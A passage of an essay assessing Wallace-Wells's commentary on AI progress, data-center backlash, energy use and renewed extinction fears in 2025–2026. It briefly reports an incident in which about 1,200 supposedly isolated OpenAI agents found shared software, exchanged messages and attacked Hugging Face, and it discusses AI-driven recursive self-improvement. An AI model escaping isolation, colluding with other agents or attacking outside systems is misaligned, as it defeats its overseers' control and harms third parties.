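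Even as a report on the mood, the column was selective. One day later The Atlantic published Wong (2025), *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, which described the industry's apocalyptic voices as more panicked and "harder to dismiss". Both writers may have been right, if casual observers were relaxing while committed worriers grew more alarmed. Some of the people Wallace-Wells cited were also less deflated than they appeared. He mentioned that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had predicted swarming superintelligence in 2024, now ran a $1.5 billion AI hedge fund instead of working on safety, but running such a fund suggests that he still believed in AI. Wallace-Wells also cited Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who wanted Silicon Valley to stop obsessing over AGI. According to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated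 it*, Schmidt had one month earlier been among the few people to foresee how quickly AI would advance in mathematics.

### The record since August 2025

Benjamin Todd has argued since March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. He joined a forecasting panel the same month Wallace-Wells's column appeared, and in October 2026 he compared the panel's expectations and his own with what had happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
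| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
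| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Nothing large yet (most forecasters) | Nothing large yet |

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected that around 2054 AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven of the most famous in mathematics. Todd reported that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. In August 2025 Wallace-Wells had treated those leaders' retreat from grand predictions as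 a sign of realism.

The claim about slow improvement has therefore proved wrong. GPT-5 was a disappointing product launch, but it did not mark the start of a plateau. Wallace-Wells's 2024 doubts about scaling look premature for the same reason.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, has since spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, so Ord may still be right that extra computing power achieves little by itself.

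The estimate is rough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate covers one company and "well-specified" tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Todd's public benchmarks also suggest a faster rate, but they too consist mostly of problems with checkable answers.

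The claim about slow adoption has held up much better. AI helped with about one work task in 18 at the end of 2025, and Todd found no large effect on GDP or jobs by October 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted this combination of fast technical progress and slow economic change. It also fits Wallace-Wells's remark about a future both distant and already present.

The bubble had not burst by November 2026, when Anthropic was preparing what might become the largest initial public offering in history. Revenue had beaten the forecasts, but investors could still lose heavily because higher revenue did not guarantee a profit. Even $100 billion a year in revenue from the two leading companies was less than the annual shortfall that the Sequoia analyst had calculated in 2024, before much of the later spending.

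METR's findings fit the normal-technology thesis less well on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to it. They expected outside obstacles to prevent it from producing superintelligence anyway, but conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. Chan and Huamani reported that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", and METR saw no shortage of data or computing power holding the company back.

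The obstacles that slow AI in a hospital or a control tower are also much weaker inside an AI company. Its engineers know the tools, want to use them and need no regulator's permission to try a new model on their own research. Self-improvement could therefore go far before diffusion slowed it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra called that extrapolation "naive", and it fails if each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

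## Data centers, public anger and renewed extinction fears, 2026

In August 2025 Wallace-Wells described AI settling into everyday life, but by May 2026 he was writing about people who wanted to stop it. The New York Times published his column "A.I. Populism Is Here. And No One Is Ready" on May 8, and a blog reposted parts of it as *The populist backlash against A.I. is accelerating* (2026). AI populism is political anger at AI companies and their leaders, whom its supporters see as a wealthy elite imposing a technology on everyone else. Wallace-Wells argued that AI's founders had worried for years about machines destroying the world but had overlooked the people who would resent them.

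Some of that resentment had turned violent, and the column covered attacks on Sam Altman's home. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the house, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. He has pleaded not guilty to several charges, including attempted murder. Days earlier someone had fired 13 shots at an Indianapolis councilman's house and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS." The argument depends mostly on politics and polls, because a few violent incidents are weak evidence of a country's mood.

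It is also a little unfair to the founders. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power," so the company had at least thought about the problem, though it seems not to have expected the public to see OpenAI itself as an example of it.

### Five companies and a paper-clip machine

Wallace-Wells counted five companies led by five men: Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He wrote that to many Americans the biggest laboratories now looked like "the new faces of American oligarchy." The companies make the future sound impersonal by promising to hand decisions to systems that even their designers cannot interpret, as Amodei has admitted. Wallace-Wells found this odd because customers know most of the people in charge by first name.

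He connected this to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's comparison of superintelligence with unrestrained capitalism. In Chiang's view, technology executives imagine a superintelligent machine that pursues one goal without limit and destroys whatever is in its way, which is roughly how they run their companies. Chiang meant this as a reason to distrust the fear of superintelligence, but the comparison can also support that fear. If AI companies do pursue growth regardless of the harm, they are especially unfit to build a superintelligence.

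The best-known version of the fear is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parable about a machine told to make paper clips. It has no other goal, so it turns everything it can reach into them, including us. Wallace-Wells saw a parallel in the United States, which spent more on AI infrastructure in 2025 than on single-family houses, despite being short of perhaps 10 million homes. By his figures, the country built 10 times as many data centers as Germany, the next biggest builder, and invested more than 20 times as much in AI as China.

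This is a good image but a loose comparison. Much of the money for AI infrastructure buys chips, and the housing shortage is older than the boom. The parable also describes a machine that nobody can stop, but Americans were stopping data centers fairly often. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Data Center Watch count cited in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on data centers, though the governor vetoed it.

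Wallace-Wells doubted that the five men would keep so much control. He pointed to diffusion, in which other people find uses for new models, work around obstacles and sometimes train narrower models for particular jobs. He thought AI might keep progressing rapidly and transform much of our lives "without all the power necessarily accruing to the leading labs."

Diffusion gives other people a share of the benefits and some bargaining power. But the internet spread to billions of users and thousands of industries, and a handful of companies still ended up controlling search, social media and online shopping. There is much better reason to expect AI to spread slowly than to expect its ownership to spread at all.

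### How quickly opinion turned

The column's best evidence was its polling. According to the climate news site Heatmap, voters in September 2025 were 2 points more likely to support a new data center in their community than to oppose it. By February 2026 they were 24 points more likely to oppose it, a swing of 26 points in five months (Wallace-Wells wrote that it took four months). In Northern Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centers in the world, opinion moved 69 points, from a net 45 in favor to a net 24 against.

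Lichtenberg reports that Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup also found that opinion on data centers shifted in February and March 2026, from an even three-way split to majority opposition. Opinion did not recover over the summer. By September, both Gallup and the Economist/YouGov poll found that at least 71 percent opposed a local data center, more than opposed a nuclear plant. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, had both welcomed the industry but moved to pause or restrict it.

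Northern Virginia is the hardest case for the companies because its residents know data centers best and have the most to gain from them. Loudoun County, at the center of the cluster, expects large tax revenue from them, which pays for schools and keeps other taxes lower, but this apparently hasn't won residents over. One likely reason is that residents stop noticing a tax benefit over time, while each new building, power line or higher electricity bill gives them another reason to complain.

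This opposition may not be populist, since someone can object to a data center's noise without caring who owns it. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 64 percent of respondents did not think building data centers rapidly was a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity rates. That looks more like a complaint about the cost of living than a revolt against oligarchs. But most Americans do not live near a proposed site, so local nuisances can hardly explain a national swing of 26 points in five months. Wallace-Wells was probably right that something broader was happening, but the pollsters did not ask about Altman or Musk, so the results cannot show how much of the opposition was about them.

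Politicians noticed the public anger. The White House had favored a hands-off approach, but in the week of the column it floated a federal review of all new proprietary models before their release, a measure that would not have addressed electricity bills.

### Electricity and climate goals

Data centers link Wallace-Wells's two subjects most directly, but he has said little about the connection. In August 2025 he treated data centers as a construction boom, gave no estimate of their emissions and mentioned energy only as something AI might help with. In February 2026 he told Buller that recent American policy was better understood "as a big bet on AI" than as an embrace of fossil fuels. This distinction matters for the climate only if the data centers run on something other than gas and coal.

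Wallace-Wells's earlier climate column, *Can we really fight climate change when we're not scared of it?* (2025), is more useful here, though it does not mention data centers. In it, he asked why emissions kept rising when more than 90 percent of the new power capacity installed worldwide in 2024 was clean. He answered that cheap renewables and booming demand can add clean energy "without retiring the dirty stuff." He took the idea of energy addition from the French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, who argues that the world has never gone through an energy transition. People even burn three times as much wood as they did a century ago.

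The journalist Lauren Leffer reports that power demand in Loudoun County grew by 340 percent between 2018 and 2023. The regional grid operator has delayed closing coal plants in Maryland and West Virginia to supply the data centers, and the utility Dominion Energy is building a gas plant 100 miles to the south. New demand can keep emissions high by delaying the closure of old coal plants, even if nobody builds new ones.

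The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In November 2026 it projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, which implies growth of about 16 percent a year. U.S. data centers used about 4.4 percent of the nation's electricity in 2023, more than the state of New York, according to Atmos' *AI’s Energy Reckoning Has Arrived*. Virginia has 663 data centers operating and nearly 600 more planned.

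Critics see this growth as a threat to climate goals because of the fossil fuels it uses and the money it absorbs. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Is Pushing Climate Goals Out of Reach, New Reports Say* describes utilities turning to fossil fuels to meet demand from AI. It covers two reports that conclude this is prolonging the use of those fuels and raising emissions from American power plants. *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) calls the boom a "massive misdirection of capital" that could have paid for the move away from fossil fuels. It also notes that reaching net zero emissions by 2050 would have taken a herculean effort in the United States even before demand forecasts jumped.

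The second argument holds only if investors who could not put their money into AI would have put it into wind farms, which seems doubtful. The first is stronger. If gas plants supplied all of the extra 515 terawatt-hours that the agency expects by 2030, at roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, they would emit about 200 million tonnes a year, around half of 1 percent of the world's emissions from fossil fuels. With coal it would be a little over 1 percent. That is a lot for one industry to add in five years, and a serious problem for Virginia's climate targets, but it would not decide whether the world warms by 2 degrees or 3. The agency has also forecast that renewables will add 10 to 20 times more electricity to world supply than data centers add to demand.

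The climate campaigner McKibben, a critic of the industry, doubts that much of the demand will appear. In *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*, he calls it "semi-speculative" because companies have planned far more data centers than they are building, and many plans would disappear if the AI bubble burst. In *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?* he draws on the energy analyst Amory Lovins, who recalls that inflated forecasts once before led to hundreds of unneeded power plants. Lovins also quotes an executive at the chipmaker Nvidia who said that some language models had become 100,000 times more efficient to run over a decade.

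The efficiency argument is the weaker of the two. Data centers used more electricity over that decade despite the gains, because cheaper computing led people to use much more of it. But the forecasts do deserve suspicion. Atmos cites an estimate that American data centers could need nearly 76 gigawatts in 2026. If they drew that much constantly, they would use about 666 terawatt-hours in a year, well above the International Energy Agency's estimate for all the world's data centers in 2025. The 76-gigawatt figure presumably measures the most that the facilities might draw at once, which utilities have to plan for, and is a much weaker guide to how much fuel will be burned.

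Overestimates can also do harm. If a utility builds a gas plant for data centers that never open, its customers may still pay for the plant, and the utility will look for another use for it.

### The return of extinction

In the May column Wallace-Wells wrote that people were talking less about near-term existential risk and more about the pragmatic side of diffusion. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy had noticed the same change in March. Its podcast notes for *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) said that 30,000 people had signed a letter demanding a pause, and that everyone had since started using AI to plan children's birthday parties. In February the researcher Mrinank Sharma had left Anthropic's safeguards team with a warning that "the world is in peril," in a post that got about a million views but was soon forgotten.

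So the remark was accurate when he made it. It stayed accurate for about four months.

In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including cofounders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." Lichtenberg reports that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon publicly and put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell," and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development.

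Earlier warnings had not spread, and Lichtenberg suggests that this one did because the public was already angry about data centers. There was no such backlash when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Lichtenberg also mentions the "availability cascade," in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so 100 million views do not make Coxon more credible than Sharma.

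This explanation leaves out what happened in between. According to The Spectator's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026), that July about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found shared software, used it to exchange 70,000 messages and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two independent investigators published reports on the episode in late August, so a reader who became more worried in September had some new evidence. With only a few warnings to compare, nobody can tell how much the evidence, the anger and luck each contributed.

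If Lichtenberg is even partly right, it complicates the contrast Wallace-Wells drew in May between the founders' fear of machines and the public's resentment of the founders. He had written as if the resentment were replacing the fear, but by September each seemed to be strengthening the other. The revival of extinction fears also counts against his claim of the previous August that AI was leaving its "prophetic phase," as climate change and nuclear weapons had. Climate rhetoric cooled when the predicted disasters arrived, and in April 2025 he wondered whether years of warnings had made those disasters easier to accept. The first real AI incidents had the opposite effect, at least for a while.

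Wallace-Wells discussed a deadly heat wave on Democracy Now! on July 6, 2026. That month he was also on a Carnegie Endowment panel about America's hot, dry summer. In describing the panel, the organizers mentioned the battles over data centers and who will pay for their power (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

### AI against climate

Other writers took up his comparison. On September 4, days before Coxon resigned, The Spectator complained that one weekend's papers had carried 156 articles on hosepipe bans but only a few paragraphs on a Russian drone that had selected its own target and killed three civilians. It argued that climate change will kill many people but "will not be the end of us," whereas AI might be. It reasoned that a one in twenty chance of losing everyone "very soon" is worse than losing many people over decades.

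The first half of The Spectator's claim is what Wallace-Wells had concluded about climate by 2022. The second half misuses the surveys of AI researchers, whose questions either covered the next century or set no time limit, and included "disempowerment" as well as extinction. The Spectator also supposed that an AI expert's most optimistic estimate would be more frightening than a climatologist's most pessimistic one, although a quarter of the researchers in the 2022 survey had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

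The arithmetic depends on what counts as a climate death. Treating the whole 5 percent as the probability of extinction gives 400 million expected deaths among eight billion people. The Spectator uses a World Health Organization figure of 250,000 extra deaths a year from climate change, or 25 million over a century. But Wallace-Wells blames air pollution for 10 million deaths a year, and that pollution comes largely from fossil fuels, as he told Buller. Even half that toll would exceed 400 million deaths within a century. Anyone who cares about expected deaths among people now alive therefore has good reason to fear coal at least as much as superintelligence. Extinction is worse mainly because it would also prevent every later generation, which The Spectator did not mention.

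In October the journalist Chico Harlan compared AI with climate change in an article that The Star ran as *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026), and the futurist Alex Steffen asked in *Is AI digital coal?* (2026) whether lessons from climate change could help people through the AI crisis. Bregman's *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* had already accused liberals of treating AI as the right once treated global warming, with one excuse after another. The analogy is fair to people who dismiss the subject without looking at it, but less fair to informed skeptics. Climate deniers were rejecting measurements, while estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are guesses, and AI researchers disagree enormously about them.

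Several writers made the opposite complaint. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. Wallace-Wells had made a similar point in 2023, when he spoke of a "bait and switch". Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed. Coxon does not fit this account well, since he quit and attacked his employer. There is also little sign of distraction in the polls, where opposition to data centers was already very high when the extinction story took off.

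Prideaux (2026), in *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine*, described friends gathered excitedly around a phone that showed a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, weeks after floods in Nepal that some of them may not have heard about. She thought AI was drawing attention away from the climate, while The Spectator thought the climate was drawing attention away from AI, and both relied on anecdotes.

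McKibben (2026), in *A human environmentalism*, called the greenhouse effect "by far the biggest threat" the world has faced, but also wanted to shut down AI as far as still possible, partly because serious people think it might kill most or all of us. These positions are consistent if he means that warming is certain and already under way while AI is a risk nobody needs to take, but they are hard to reconcile if "biggest" refers to the number of people who might die.
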